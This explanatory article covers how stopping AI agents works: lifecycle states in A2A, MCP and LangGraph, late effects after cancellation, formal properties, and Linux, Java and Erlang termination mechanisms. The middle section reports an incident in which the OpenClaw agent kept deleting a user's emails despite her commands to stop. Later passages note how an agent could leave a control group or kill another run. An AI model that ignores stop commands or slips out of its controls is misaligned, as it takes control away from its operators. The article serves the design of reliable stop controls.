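# Lifecycle states and irrevocable termination in multi-agent AI systems

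## What does it mean for an AI agent to be terminated?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move records between business systems, often with several agents sharing one job. The software that runs the agents keeps a status for each piece of work, usually some version of pending, running, completed or terminated. A person who presses a stop button relies mostly on that status to learn what happened. But "terminated" can mean several different things, and an operator who reads too much into it may believe that a payment can no longer go out when it still can.

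### Models, runtimes and runs

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, starts from the fact that a language model on its own only writes text. A second program, the runtime (Joshi's word is "harness"), sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it requests, sends back the results and repeats this until the work is done. A tool call is the model's request for one such action, such as looking up an order. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, not a decision, because the runtime can refuse it. Since the model can affect the outside world only through the runtime, stop controls act on the runtime and whatever it has started.

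A run is one execution of an agent, or a group of agents, on one request, and it has its own identifier. In a group, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns parts of the work to others, called sub-agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, includes only systems that can change things on a computer, choose their own tools and reliably make at least three tool calls without help. A chatbot does not count as an agent just because it can search the web.

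### The refund desk

Imagine an online shop that leaves refunds to agents. A customer writes that a $240 coat never arrived. The runtime opens a run for the complaint and starts an orchestrator, which directs three sub-agents:

- The lookup agent reads order and delivery records and cannot change them.
- The payment agent can order refunds. It holds a token, a digital credential that the shop's payment provider accepts as proof of permission, and it passes its orders to a small background service that resends each one until the provider accepts it.
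- The email agent writes to customers and puts its messages in an outgoing queue, from which a mail server collects them.

A shop employee, the operator, watches all this on a dashboard with a stop button. The lookup agent finds no record of a delivery. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to refund $240 and the email agent to confirm it. Then the operator notices the courier's photograph of the coat on the customer's doorstep and presses stop while the refund is in progress.

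An effect is a change that an agent causes outside the runtime. There are two here: the customer gets money and the customer gets an email. Working out the amount or drafting the message changes nothing outside the runtime. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines an effect's commit point as the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the effect on its own. Khan's examples are the handoff of an email for delivery and the request that captures a payment. For the coat, the commit point comes when the provider accepts the refund order. After that, the shop can write to the customer and ask for the money back, but the payment tool cannot withdraw the order on its own.

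The operator may press the stop button before the payment agent sends the order, while the order is in transit, or after the provider has accepted it. If the provider has already accepted the order, no stop button can help. If the order is still in transit, the result depends on systems that the dashboard does not show.

### The status and the work

The dashboard's status follows a state machine, which is a fixed list of states with rules for which state may follow which. At the refund desk, "pending" may become "running", and "running" may become "completed" or "terminated". Those last two are terminal states, meaning that no other state may follow them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents reach tools, uses the same idea for slow jobs. Its *Tasks* specification describes each task as a durable state machine that carries information about the underlying execution.

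The rules govern the record, but programmers must separately keep that record consistent with the work, and they make ordinary mistakes in doing so. In one of Joshi's cases, a piece of code handles an error locally and stores it as "completed", so the history looks healthy.

The vocabulary also varies between products. Anthropic sells a service that runs agents in sessions, and according to Claude Platform Docs' *Session operations*, a session that finishes its work becomes "idle", not "terminated". A session is labeled "terminated" if it hits an unrecoverable error or someone archives it. An idle session can still have a workflow open.

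### Four claims in one word

When the refund desk's dashboard changes to "terminated", the operator could take it as any of four claims:

- Record: the run is in a terminal state, and its status will not change again.
- Execution: no process that belongs to the run is still working on any machine, and this includes the sub-agents' processes.
- Authority: nothing that the run held or left behind, such as a credential, a queued message or an unfinished request, can cause a further effect.
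- Restart: nothing will start the agent on this job again.

An agent can be recorded as terminated while it is still running. The easiest stop button to build writes "terminated" into a database and sends the agents a message asking them to finish. If the payment agent's process is waiting for a network reply at that moment, it will not read the message until the reply arrives. The refund then goes through, and the process stops a second later, after the dashboard has already changed. The Model Context Protocol explicitly allows this. A server that receives a cancellation request must acknowledge it but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the request. A client that does so and marks its own copy "terminated" has a final record that does not show whether the work stopped or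 completed.

Suppose instead that the button kills every process of the run at once. This ends execution but not the run's authority. The confirmation email is already in the outgoing queue, and the mail server, which was never part of the run, collects it ten minutes later. The background service still has the refund order and keeps resending it with a valid token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a harder case. Their controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token that began the work and detects that the local process has exited. Before the shutdown, though, the work had left a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect. All three observations are accurate, but they don't show that the work can do no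 more. Zhu and Wang call the missing condition quiescence, which means that the stopped work's authority can cause no further effect.

The shop can terminate the old run as fully as possible by revoking its token, emptying both queues and getting the provider's confirmation that no order is outstanding. But the customer's complaint is still open, and every hour a scheduled job sends all open complaints to the refund desk. At eleven o'clock, the job creates a new run with a new identifier and a new token. The orchestrator reads the same complaint and the payment agent orders the same refund, even though the first three claims about the old run are still true.

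Protocol rules against restarting a task apply to its record, so they do not prevent the work itself from resuming. Under the A2A protocol, a standard for messages between agents, a task in a terminal state cannot restart, and A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* directs any follow-up into a new task within the same context. This keeps the history clean, as intended, but allows the work to continue in the new task.

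The four claims do not form a sequence in which each implies those before it. An agent's authority can end while it is still executing. For example, a payment agent whose token is no longer valid may keep looping all night, wasting computing time without being able to issue refunds. Leaving an agent running after a grant of authority ends is sometimes the right outcome. Zhu and Wang discuss a worker that serves two separate grants, much as one lookup agent might serve several complaints at once, and point out that killing it to end one grant would destroy valid work under the other. The record can also be out of date. If the machine loses power, every process on it stops, but the stored status may remain "running" for days.

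All four claims can also be true even if the agent's earlier actions are not reversed. If the provider accepted the refund one second before the operator pressed stop, the $240 is still gone.

### Pausing, cancelling, killing, deleting

Stop buttons differ in both what they do and what they report. A pause suspends a run, for example while a person decides whether to approve a payment, and keeps its state so that it can continue. A pause implies none of the four claims, because the run is meant to resume.

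Cooperative cancellation is a request to stop that works only if the running code checks for it and complies. Forced termination comes from outside the program and does not need its cooperation. A case from February 2026 shows the difference, although it rests on one user's account. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. It began deleting emails and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when a runtime replaces old conversation with a summary to save space. She ended it from the computer it was running on. A typed command is an especially weak form of cooperative cancellation because the model receives it as more text and may not act on it, whereas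 ending the program on its host machine works regardless of the model's reply.

Forced termination stops only the processes it targets and gives them no chance to clean up. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, call termination "nontrivial" for agents because tool calls may be outstanding and the agent may have passed tokens on to others. They want the runtime to follow fixed cleanup rules by cancelling the calls in flight, revoking the tokens, closing the sessions and writing a closing entry in the audit log. If a call cannot be cancelled, the runtime should record how it will repair the result. At the refund desk, the repair could be a letter asking the customer to return the $240.

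Deletion mainly removes information, though it sounds like the most final step. On Anthropic's service, deleting a session permanently erases its record, its events and the sandbox (the isolated environment in which it worked). According to Claude Platform Docs, the agent's definition, its memory stores and the vaults that hold credentials survive, so anyone with access to them can start a new session. An operator must interrupt a running session before deleting it, but an interrupt does not end an open workflow. If the refund desk's operator only interrupted the run and then deleted it, the shop could lose the record of whether the refund order had gone out.

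Many products offer less choice than this. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers found no such documentation for four agents that act autonomously. These counts come from public documents rather than tests, so they show what a buyer can learn in advance, not how well the controls work. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. The shop would then have to halt every customer's refund to stop one.

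### Stopping a run leaves the model as it was

A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in files on its host's servers. A run sends text to the model and gets text back. Stopping the run leaves the weights unchanged. News reports about "shutting down an AI" often don't distinguish between the run and the model.

All four agents at the refund desk may use the same model, and thousands of other companies may be using it at the same time. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Stopping the refund run therefore doesn't affect the model's availability elsewhere or correct its behaviour. If the model tends to accept customers' claims too readily, the next run will start with the same tendency.

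Withdrawing the model would not stop the refund either, because the background service can resend an order and the mail server can deliver an email without a model. Nine of the 30 products also let their users choose among model providers, so a business that loses one model could restart the same agent with another.

### Why a safety case depends on the answer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and stress that a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until decommissioning.

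If the shop wrote a safety case for its refund desk, it would probably argue that an operator can halt a wrong refund before the money leaves. Suppose the evidence is a test in which the dashboard read "terminated" within a second of every press. That test supports the record claim, but preventing a payment depends on the authority claim, and the test didn't cover the background service or the token. Feakins and colleagues criticise one frontier AI safety-case framework for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect them. Using a log of status labels as evidence that "the agent stops when told" would repeat that mistake.

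Other dangers require different claims about termination. It may be enough to show that every process ends if the concern is agents running up a computing bill. But if a faulty orchestrator works through open complaints overnight, when nobody is watching the dashboard, the shop has to show that the hourly job will not start it again.

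## Which states do agent frameworks and protocols record?

Anyone who cites a status label as evidence has to know what it means in the system that recorded it. Many current status labels come from two protocols, A2A for messages between agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools.

### The current lists

A2A is more settled than MCP's tasks. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol. MCP introduced tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025. The project then took them out of the core protocol and rebuilt them as an optional extension, partly because of feedback from implementers, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change. The extension is part of a large revision scheduled for 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The table lists both the experimental feature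 and the extension because they treat cancellation differently.

LangChain makes LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and offers a server that runs them. LangChain's *RunStatus* lists six statuses for a run.

| System | Before and during work | Waiting | Ended | Who can ask to cancel | Can an ended record change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | submitted, working | input required, authentication required | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | the client | No. Further work needs a new task |
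| MCP, November 2025 | working | input required | completed, failed, cancelled | the side that made the request | No, but the server may delete it |
| MCP Tasks extension | working | input required | completed, failed, cancelled | the client | No, but the server may delete it after a time limit |
| LangGraph hosted runs | pending, running | no separate status | success, error, timeout, interrupted | a client of the server, for one run or many | A cancel request returns an error |

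A2A also has a ninth state, "unspecified", which exists only because its data format needs a value for zero. MCP has no state for work that hasn't started. Under the 2025 rules, every task starts as "working", so an operator can't tell from the status whether a refund has begun, even though cancelling it is safest before then. None of the four lists has a state for a run that is still going after someone has asked to cancel it.

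The same word can also mean different things in different products. A2A calls its two waiting states "interrupted", and a task can continue from either. According to LangChain's guide, an ordinary cancel request on LangGraph's server stops the worker and marks the run "interrupted". TanStack, a maker of open-source programming libraries, uses "interrupted" for a pause in which the agent waits for a person and "aborted" for an explicit cancellation. TanStack's *RunStatus* insists that the two not be conflated. If a user loses the connection to a stored run, its status stays "running" because the agent is still running.

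Labels can differ even within one protocol. A2A offers three message formats that are meant to be functionally equivalent, but Corti, a company that makes agents available over A2A, documents an exception in its REST interface, which reports both "rejected" and "authentication required" as "failed", with an explanatory message. A task that needs authentication can still resume, but a client that checks only the status field would treat it as finished.

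### One refund as an A2A task

Suppose that the refund desk's orchestrator and payment agent communicate over A2A. The orchestrator is the client, and the payment agent runs behind a server. A $240 refund could go like this:

1. The orchestrator sends a message asking for the refund. The server creates a task, gives it an identifier and marks it "submitted".
2. The payment agent begins, and the task becomes "working".
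3. The shop wants a person to confirm any refund above $200, so the task moves to "input required". The orchestrator replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the task returns to "working".
4. The payment provider accepts the order, and the server marks the task "completed".

A task can also end in two other ways without being cancelled. It becomes "failed" if it ends in an error, and "rejected" if the agent decides not to do it. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent may reject a task at the outset or later, after finding that it can't or won't proceed.

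If the operator presses stop during the third step, the orchestrator sends a cancel request. The server tries to cancel the task, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee success. For example, the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. The reply contains the task's current state, so a successful reply does not by itself prove that the task has stopped.

A cancel request sent after the fourth step returns an error, because a task in a terminal state can no longer be cancelled. Repeated cancel requests have the same effect as one, though the replies can differ. If the server has already deleted the cancelled task, a second request may return "task not found". That error can also mean that the identifier was mistyped, the task expired, or the task completed before the server deleted it, so the operator can't learn anything about the $240 from it.

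A client can follow a task through a live stream of updates. The server must close the stream once the task reaches a terminal state, and it refuses new subscriptions after that. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Method* page tells clients to expect no further updates on a task after a cancel call, where the agent supports cancellation. The updates therefore end just when an operator would want to hear about a late effect (an effect that passes its commit point after the caller was told that the run had stopped). The orchestrator would have to ask the payment provider, because it cannot look inside the payment agent to check. As Ghumare explains, A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so a client cannot see its tools, memory or internal plan.

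### The same refund as an MCP task

The payment agent, for its part, reaches the provider through a refund tool. Suppose that the tool sits behind an MCP server with the Tasks extension:

1. The agent calls the tool and declares that it can handle tasks. The server either answers at once or returns a task, and the choice is the server's alone. It must store the task durably before it hands over the identifier.
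2. The task is "working". The agent asks for its status at intervals that the server suggests.
3. The tool needs a confirmation, so the task becomes "input required", and the next status reply contains the question. The agent sends the answer and the server acknowledges it. The status may take a moment longer to return to "working".
4. The task becomes "completed", and its record now holds the tool's result.

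Under the Model Context Protocol extension, a task can be "completed" even if its tool reports an error. For example, if the customer has closed the card account and the provider declines the refund, the tool still returns a result, flagged as an error. Such a task was "failed" under the November 2025 rules, but it is "completed" under the extension because the protocol now reserves "failed" for errors in the underlying message exchange. A shop that upgrades its software without changing its dashboard could therefore see its count of failed refunds drop even though no more customers are getting their money.

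Each task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it "failed" and later delete it. A refund task marked "failed" may therefore be an expired record, and the customer may or may not have received the money.

### Work that outlives a cancellation

The two MCP versions differ most on work that continues after a cancel request. For example, the operator may press stop while the refund order is in transit, and the provider may accept the order half a second later.

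Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules, a server that receives a cancellation request should try to stop the work. Whether or not it succeeds, it must change the status to "cancelled" before it replies, and the status must stay "cancelled" even if the work runs to completion. The operator gets a quick answer that never changes, but a shop could still pay out a $240 refund that is permanently recorded as cancelled.

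The extension requires the server only to acknowledge the cancellation request, so the same task can still end as "completed", with the provider's confirmation attached. That final record is better evidence because it is accurate about the half-second case, but only a client that follows the task to its end will see it. A dashboard that shows "cancelled" as soon as the acknowledgement arrives has the same weakness as the 2025 rules, even though the server has the correct status.

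A "cancelled" status under the extension is the server's own report that the request was cancelled before completion. The extension has no test for whether every worker behind the server has stopped, so a safety case that relies on the status needs to explain how that particular server determines this.

The 2025 rules also restrict who may cancel a task. Where a server can identify its callers, they tie each task to the authorisation used to create it, and the server must refuse cancel requests made under any other. This prevents strangers from stopping the shop's refunds, but it could also block the shop's own operator if the payment agent created the task under its service account and the dashboard sends the cancel request under the operator's login. A test that uses the agent's own credentials wouldn't reveal the problem.

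### When "completed" and "cancelled" collide

A race occurs when a worker finishes a task at almost the same moment as someone cancels it. The worker and the code behind the stop button both read the status as "working", so the worker prepares to write "completed" while the other code prepares to write "cancelled". If both write unconditionally, the later write replaces the earlier one. The operator may see "cancelled" turn into "completed", which no protocol in the table permits.

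The remedy is an atomic update, in which the database checks the old value and writes the new one in a single step. The stop button's instruction becomes "set this task to cancelled if it is still working or waiting for input", and the worker's instruction has the same condition. Whichever arrives first succeeds, and the other is refused. Both protocols require the server to refuse to cancel a completed task, but they leave the method to the programmer. A server that checks the status in one step and writes it in another can break this rule under load, even if it passes every test that sends requests one at a time.

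An atomic update determines only which label the record gets. Suppose the provider accepts the refund at 200 milliseconds past the hour, the stop button writes "cancelled" at 300, and the worker tries to write "completed" at 400. The database correctly rejects the worker's update. The record is final and consistent, but it is misleading because the money left before anyone cancelled. A runtime can reduce the harm by storing the outcome of each effect separately from the run's status, so that the operator sees that the run was cancelled but the refund was paid.

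### "Failed" may mean "try again"

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) has the most detailed formal model of the agent task lifecycle among the works discussed here. The model draws on the specifications and reference implementations of both A2A and MCP, and follows one sub-task, a piece of a user's request, through 11 states. Unlike in A2A and MCP, failure is not a final state in this model.

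A sub-task starts as CREATED. It stays in AWAITING DEPENDENCY until the other sub-tasks it needs have finished, then becomes READY. A sub-task assigned to an outside agent or tool passes through DISPATCHING to IN PROGRESS, and ends as COMPLETED if it succeeds. An execution error moves it to FAILED, from which the system may try again (RETRY SCHEDULED) or hand the work to a substitute (FALLBACK SELECTED). The sub-task reaches ERROR, which is final, only when every recovery option has failed. A user or an outside agent can also move it to CANCELED at various points.

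A task marked FAILED in this model can still be retried, whereas A2A treats "failed" as a terminal state. If the refund desk's runtime follows the retry model and its dashboard uses A2A's meanings, an operator who sees "failed" may reasonably issue the refund by hand. The scheduled retry then issues it again, and the customer receives $480 in total.

"Cancelled" can be provisional too. In July 2026, a LangChain customer posted a server log in a forum thread called *Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*. The server was shutting down and had used up its 180-second grace period for runs to finish. According to the log, any runs still going would be cancelled and then retried on a healthy machine, so the cancellation was meant to move the work rather than end it.

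LangGraph can also leave no final state. According to LangChain's interface description, if a caller chooses "rollback" instead of the default when cancelling a run, the server cancels the run and then deletes it and its checkpoints (the saved copies of its progress). This is convenient for a user who wants to start afresh but, like deleting a session, it can erase the shop's record of the refund order.

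### What temporal logic can state about a stop

Allegrini and colleagues wrote 14 properties for the sub-task lifecycle in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system may behave over time. Most are either liveness properties, which require that something desirable eventually happens, or safety properties, which require that something undesirable never happens. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "safety case". A finite log can show that a safety property has been broken, but not that a liveness property has, because the awaited event might still happen.

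Three of the 14 bear directly on termination:

- `AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))`. AG means "at every moment of every possible execution", and AF means "sooner or later, however the execution goes". In words, every sub-task eventually ends. This is a liveness property.
- `AG(state = CANCELED → AX(state = CANCELED))`. AX means "at the next step, whatever it is". A cancelled sub-task is still cancelled one step later, and because the rule applies again at that step, it stays cancelled for good. This is a safety property, and ERROR has an identical one.
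- `AG(state = COMPLETED → previous_state = IN PROGRESS)`. A sub-task can complete only if it was in progress just before, which is also a safety property.

A developer can give formulas like these to a model checker, a program that searches a system model's possible executions for violations. This is far more thorough than testing a stop button a few dozen times, but it guarantees only the properties that the formulas express, and the formulas have several gaps.

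The liveness property requires a sub-task to end eventually but sets no deadline, so a sub-task that takes a month satisfies it as well as one that takes a second. The 14 properties make CANCELED and ERROR permanent but not COMPLETED, so a system could reopen completed work without violating any of them.

Two further liveness properties conflict with permanent cancellation. One requires that a READY sub-task which needs an outside agent eventually reaches DISPATCHING, and the other that every DISPATCHING sub-task eventually reaches IN PROGRESS. If an operator cancels the sub-task in either state, it stays cancelled, which violates the property. Read literally, the properties forbid cancelling such work between the moment it is ready and the moment it starts, which is the best time to cancel a payment. Adding CANCELED to the permitted outcomes would fix this, and the property for FALLBACK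 SELECTED already includes it.

The largest gap is that all 14 properties describe the sub-task's state, and none covers what happens in the outside world after that state becomes CANCELED. The late refund therefore satisfies all of them. A property that excluded it might be `AG(state = CANCELED → AG ¬commit)`, where `commit` is true at the moment one of the sub-task's effects passes its commit point. This means that nothing the sub-task set in motion takes effect after its cancellation. To check this, an engineer would have to add the outgoing mail queue, the background service that resends orders and the payment provider to the model, because late effects come from them.

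### Who decides that the work is complete?

In most of these systems, the side doing the work decides whether a task is "completed". Ghumare reproduces a short A2A agent adapted from the project's sample code. Its program calls the agent, waits for an answer, publishes it and then posts "completed" with the text "Done!", without checking the answer against the request. This is reasonable in a sample, but if a developer copies the pattern into the refund desk, the task will complete whenever the payment agent returns some text, even if that text reports a refund the agent never ordered.

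The formal model has the same limit. Its property for COMPLETED constrains only the order of states, so a sub-task can't complete without having started, but one that started, did the wrong thing and stopped still satisfies the property.

Agent groups are known to end tasks too early or without verifying them. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier empirical work that traced a large share of multi-agent system failures to poor coordination between agents and to tasks that were not properly verified or terminated. The limits of individual models explained only part of the failures.

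For refunds, the payment provider's own list of accepted refunds offers better evidence. A small program that doesn't use the model can look up the order there before the runtime writes "completed". The same lookup after a cancellation would show whether the provider accepted the refund anyway. Tasks such as "write a polite apology" have no external record to check, so marking them "completed" will still depend on someone's judgment.

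### More than one status

A single status field has to record several kinds of information at once, a difficulty that predates language models. FIPA, a standards body for an earlier generation of software agents, defined a platform with a central directory of agents and a lifecycle that included the states initiated, active, suspended, waiting and in transit. JADE, a widely known toolkit, implemented it. These states described the agent itself, whereas A2A's describe one task and are visible only to the client that requested it. An A2A client can therefore see that a refund is "working" and not know that the agent handling it has crashed.

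FIPA's lifecycle, Gosmar and colleagues object, had only one dimension, so an agent couldn't be active and impaired at the same time. Their proposal, a draft dated October 2026 that no standards body has endorsed, splits an agent's status into five:

- lifecycle, such as idle, busy, stopping or offline;
- health, such as degraded or blocked by a supplier's usage limit;
- task, with A2A's states plus several more, among them "retrying" and "timed out";
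- floor, which records whose turn it is to speak in a conversation among agents;
- governance, such as "under review" or "quarantined".

The payment agent could then be busy, degraded and quarantined at once, with one task working and another awaiting approval. Since "retrying" is a separate state, "failed" can be final. The status server returns an error if an agent tries to move a task out of a terminal state. This keeps the record stable, but a worker that finishes after a cancellation cannot report in the task dimension that it finished.

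The strongest part of the draft is its rules for who reports what. A crashed agent can't report its own crash, so each agent sends a regular heartbeat signal, and the server marks it "unreachable" after two and a half missed intervals. The server keeps displaying the agent's last known task states but should mark them as out of date, because they may no longer be true. A program may keep sending heartbeats from one thread while its main work hangs in another, so agents can also include a counter that rises with each completed step. If the counter stops while an agent still has work to do, the server marks the agent "stalled". Supervisors, guardrails and operators can also report on an agent, and the agent can't clear a quarantine that one of them has imposed.

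The draft has such rules of precedence for lifecycle, health and governance. It has none for tasks, except that the server can declare a timeout, so "completed" is largely self-declared here too. The "offline" state also depends on the agent's own report. When an agent signs off, the server marks it offline and stops monitoring it, so a faulty agent that signed off but kept working would go unmonitored.

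None of the five dimensions records what an agent can still do. When an operator quarantines an agent, the draft lets them withdraw the credential the agent uses to report to the status server. The server then rejects the agent's messages, and the dashboard soon shows it as "unreachable". The payment agent uses a separate token for the payment provider, so unless someone withdraws that too, it can keep issuing refunds while quarantined and shown as unreachable.

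## What do operating systems, Erlang and Kubernetes guarantee when they stop a program?

Stopping the payment agent requires acting on its running program, because changing its status to "quarantined" or "cancelled" does not stop it. Engineers have worked on how to stop programs for more than fifty years. Linux, the operating system on most servers, can end any program on its own machine. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson created in the 1980s for telephone switches, has unusually exact rules for stopping and restarting groups of small programs. Kubernetes starts and stops programs across many machines at once. Agent runtimes commonly run on Linux and often on Kubernetes, so any gaps in how those systems stop programs also affect how reliably an agent can be stopped.

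### Linux: a request and a kill

A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number, the process ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls when each process runs. A process can use the kernel to send another process a signal, which is a numbered notification. Linux inherited this design from Unix, an operating system from around 1970.

SIGTERM is the signal for requesting that a process stop. By default it ends the process, but according to Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, a program may catch SIGTERM and run its own code, ignore it, or block it until later. A well-written payment agent would catch it, wait for the provider's answer to the current refund order, record the answer and exit, but a badly written one might catch it and keep working. If ten SIGTERMs arrive while a process is blocking the signal, it later receives only one, so sending the signal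 repeatedly doesn't help.

No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends the process without giving it a chance to clean up. If SIGKILL arrives after the provider has accepted the $240 refund but before the agent has recorded the provider's response, the shop's database will not show the refund. Programs cannot block SIGSTOP either, but it only pauses the process, which keeps its memory and can continue later.

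A stop button can also fail because a child process inherits its parent's ignored signals. These signals stay ignored when the parent copies itself to create the child (fork) and when the child replaces its program with a different one (exec). If a developer makes the runtime ignore SIGTERM to protect it from accidental shutdowns, every sub-agent it launches will also ignore SIGTERM unless the sub-agent's own code changes the setting. The same sub-agent would stop as expected if an engineer started it by hand and sent it SIGTERM.

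### Processes that outlast SIGKILL

Even SIGKILL can take a while to work. In *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes*, Down (2024) traces this delay to the way hardware moves data. When a program reads a file, the storage device often writes the data directly into memory. The kernel must keep that memory in place until the transfer ends, so it puts the process into uninterruptible sleep, shown as "D" in the process list. A SIGKILL sent during the transfer can't take effect until it ends. This usually takes a tiny fraction of a second, but faulty hardware may never finish the transfer.

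Some processes that show a "D" can still be killed. Linux also has a killable form of this sleep, which a fatal signal can end because the process will never run its own code again. Down found 539 lines in the kernel source that refer to it. One of Down's demonstration programs shows a "D" and still dies from an ordinary signal. However, a process that tries to write to a frozen filesystem survives SIGKILL until someone unfreezes the filesystem. A team could use this to find out what its stop button shows when a process won't die.

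On most Linux machines, a program called systemd starts and stops background services. If processes remain after its final SIGKILL, systemd marks the service "failed" and leaves the next step to the user. Here "failed" means that the stop failed, but an operator could easily read it as "ended". The other options that Down considers also have drawbacks. A reboot clears the stuck process but is slow and can lose data. Treating the process as no longer part of the service allows a replacement to start, but running both at once may be unsafe.

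At the refund desk, a process stuck in this way could not decide to issue another refund. When its sleep ends, the kernel finishes the current operation, then kills the process before any of its own code runs. That operation could still matter if, for example, it writes an email to a disk where the mail server collects outgoing messages.

A zombie is a process that has ended but whose parent hasn't yet collected the result. It still appears in the process list, so a monitor that looks only for the payment agent's process ID could report a dead agent as alive. According to the Linux manual page *wait(2)*, the kernel keeps only the zombie's ID, how it ended and what resources it used. The zombie can't run, but it takes up an entry in the process table, and a full table prevents new processes from starting. If the parent ends too, init (the machine's first process) or a designated substitute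 adopts the zombie and removes it.

The `wait` call, which a parent uses to collect a child process's result, also gives good evidence that the child has ended. It returns either the exit code that the child chose or the number of the signal that killed it. Since the result comes from the kernel, a faulty agent can't claim to have exited while it is still running. However, `wait` covers only the parent's own children, and the payment agent may have started processes of its own.

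### Killing everything a run has started

When a parent process is killed on Linux, its children keep running under a new parent, usually init. An operator can instead signal a process group, which children join automatically, but a child can leave the group by calling setsid, which makes it the only process in a new group, as Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)* (2026) describes. Programs do this for ordinary reasons, such as to keep running after a user logs out. If the payment agent launched its resending service this way, a signal to the agent's group would not reach the service.

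Control groups solve this problem. A control group is a set of processes that the Linux kernel tracks and limits together. *Control Group v2*, part of the kernel documentation, specifies that every new process starts in its parent's control group, and calling setsid doesn't change its group. When a program writes "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and its subgroups. The kernel also handles processes that start during the kill, which a script that lists processes and kills them one by one can miss.

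The kernel also maintains a "populated" flag for each group, which changes to 0 when no live process remains in the group or its subgroups. For work on a single machine, this is much better evidence for the execution claim than a dashboard label, because the kernel counts the processes itself without relying on agents' reports.

This works only if all the agent's processes are in the group. A process with enough permission can move itself to another group, so the runtime must not let the agent write to the files that control membership. If an agent asks Docker, a background service that runs programs in isolation, to start a program, the new process is also outside the group because it is not the agent's child.

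Access to the kill file needs protection as well. Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, points out in a proposed addition to the kernel's manual that writing to this file bypasses the usual rules on who may signal whom. This lets a stop button kill a run without full administrator rights, but an agent that gained access to another run's file could also end that run.

Linux guarantees that a process runs no more of its own code once SIGKILL takes effect, and that a control-group kill reaches every process in the group on that machine. It does not guarantee how soon a process will stop or that any cleanup will happen. Another program, such as systemd, can still restart the agent.

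### Why nobody can safely kill a thread

A process can contain several threads, which run side by side and share its memory. Many frameworks also keep several agents inside one process; *Quine* (Ke, 2026) names LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI as examples. If the refund desk's agents share a process, SIGKILL ends all of them. Linux can direct a signal at one thread, but a terminating signal still ends the entire process.

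Java once had a method, Thread.stop, that let one thread end another at any point. Suppose the shop's process keeps a $1,000 refund budget and a list of refunds in memory. The payment thread takes a lock so that no other thread can read the budget and the list while they don't match. It reduces the budget to $760, but another thread stops it just before it adds the $240 refund to the list. Thread.stop releases the stopped thread's locks, so the other agents now read a budget and a list that don't match. Leaving the lock in place would be no better, because every thread that needed it would wait forever.

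Java's developers deprecated Thread.stop in 1998, and since Java 20, released in 2023, calling it has raised an error. They recommend interrupt, a cooperative request that a thread waiting on a network connection may not respond to. An operator who must be able to stop one agent by force should therefore run it in its own process or use a language whose small units of work don't share memory.

### Erlang: rules for stopping a family of processes

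A single Linux process can hold hundreds of thousands of Erlang processes, which cooperate mainly by sending one another messages. Each has private memory, so Erlang's runtime can end one without leaving half-finished changes in another's memory. The stopping procedure in OTP, the set of libraries and design rules that comes with Erlang, relies on this.

Two Erlang processes can link to each other. When one ends, the runtime sends the other an exit signal with the reason. If the reason is anything other than "normal", the receiver ends too, and the runtime signals the processes linked to it. A crash in the orchestrator could thus stop all three sub-agents, so none continues without a coordinator. A process can also trap exit signals, in which case it receives them as ordinary messages and keeps running.

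A process can't trap an explicit request to end it with the reason "kill". It ends regardless of what its code contains. Its linked processes then receive the reason "killed", which they can trap. If "kill" passed along the links unchanged, killing one process could destroy every process connected to it.

OTP programs rarely send these signals by hand. They use a supervisor, a process that starts, watches and stops other processes, its children. Each child has a shutdown value:

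- A number of milliseconds. The supervisor sends an exit signal with the reason "shutdown", waits that long and then kills the child. The default for an ordinary worker is 5,000, or five seconds.
- `infinity`. The supervisor sends the same request and waits as long as the child takes.
- `brutal_kill`. The supervisor kills the child at once.

A worker can use the five seconds only if it traps exit signals. Otherwise the "shutdown" signal ends it immediately and its cleanup code never runs.

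A supervisor normally stops its children one at a time, in the reverse of their start order. Suppose the refund desk starts a database connection, then the email agent, the payment agent and finally the orchestrator. The orchestrator stops first, so it can't hand out new work, and the database connection stops last, so the agents can still save their results. If each child has five seconds to stop, the shutdown should take about 20 seconds at most.

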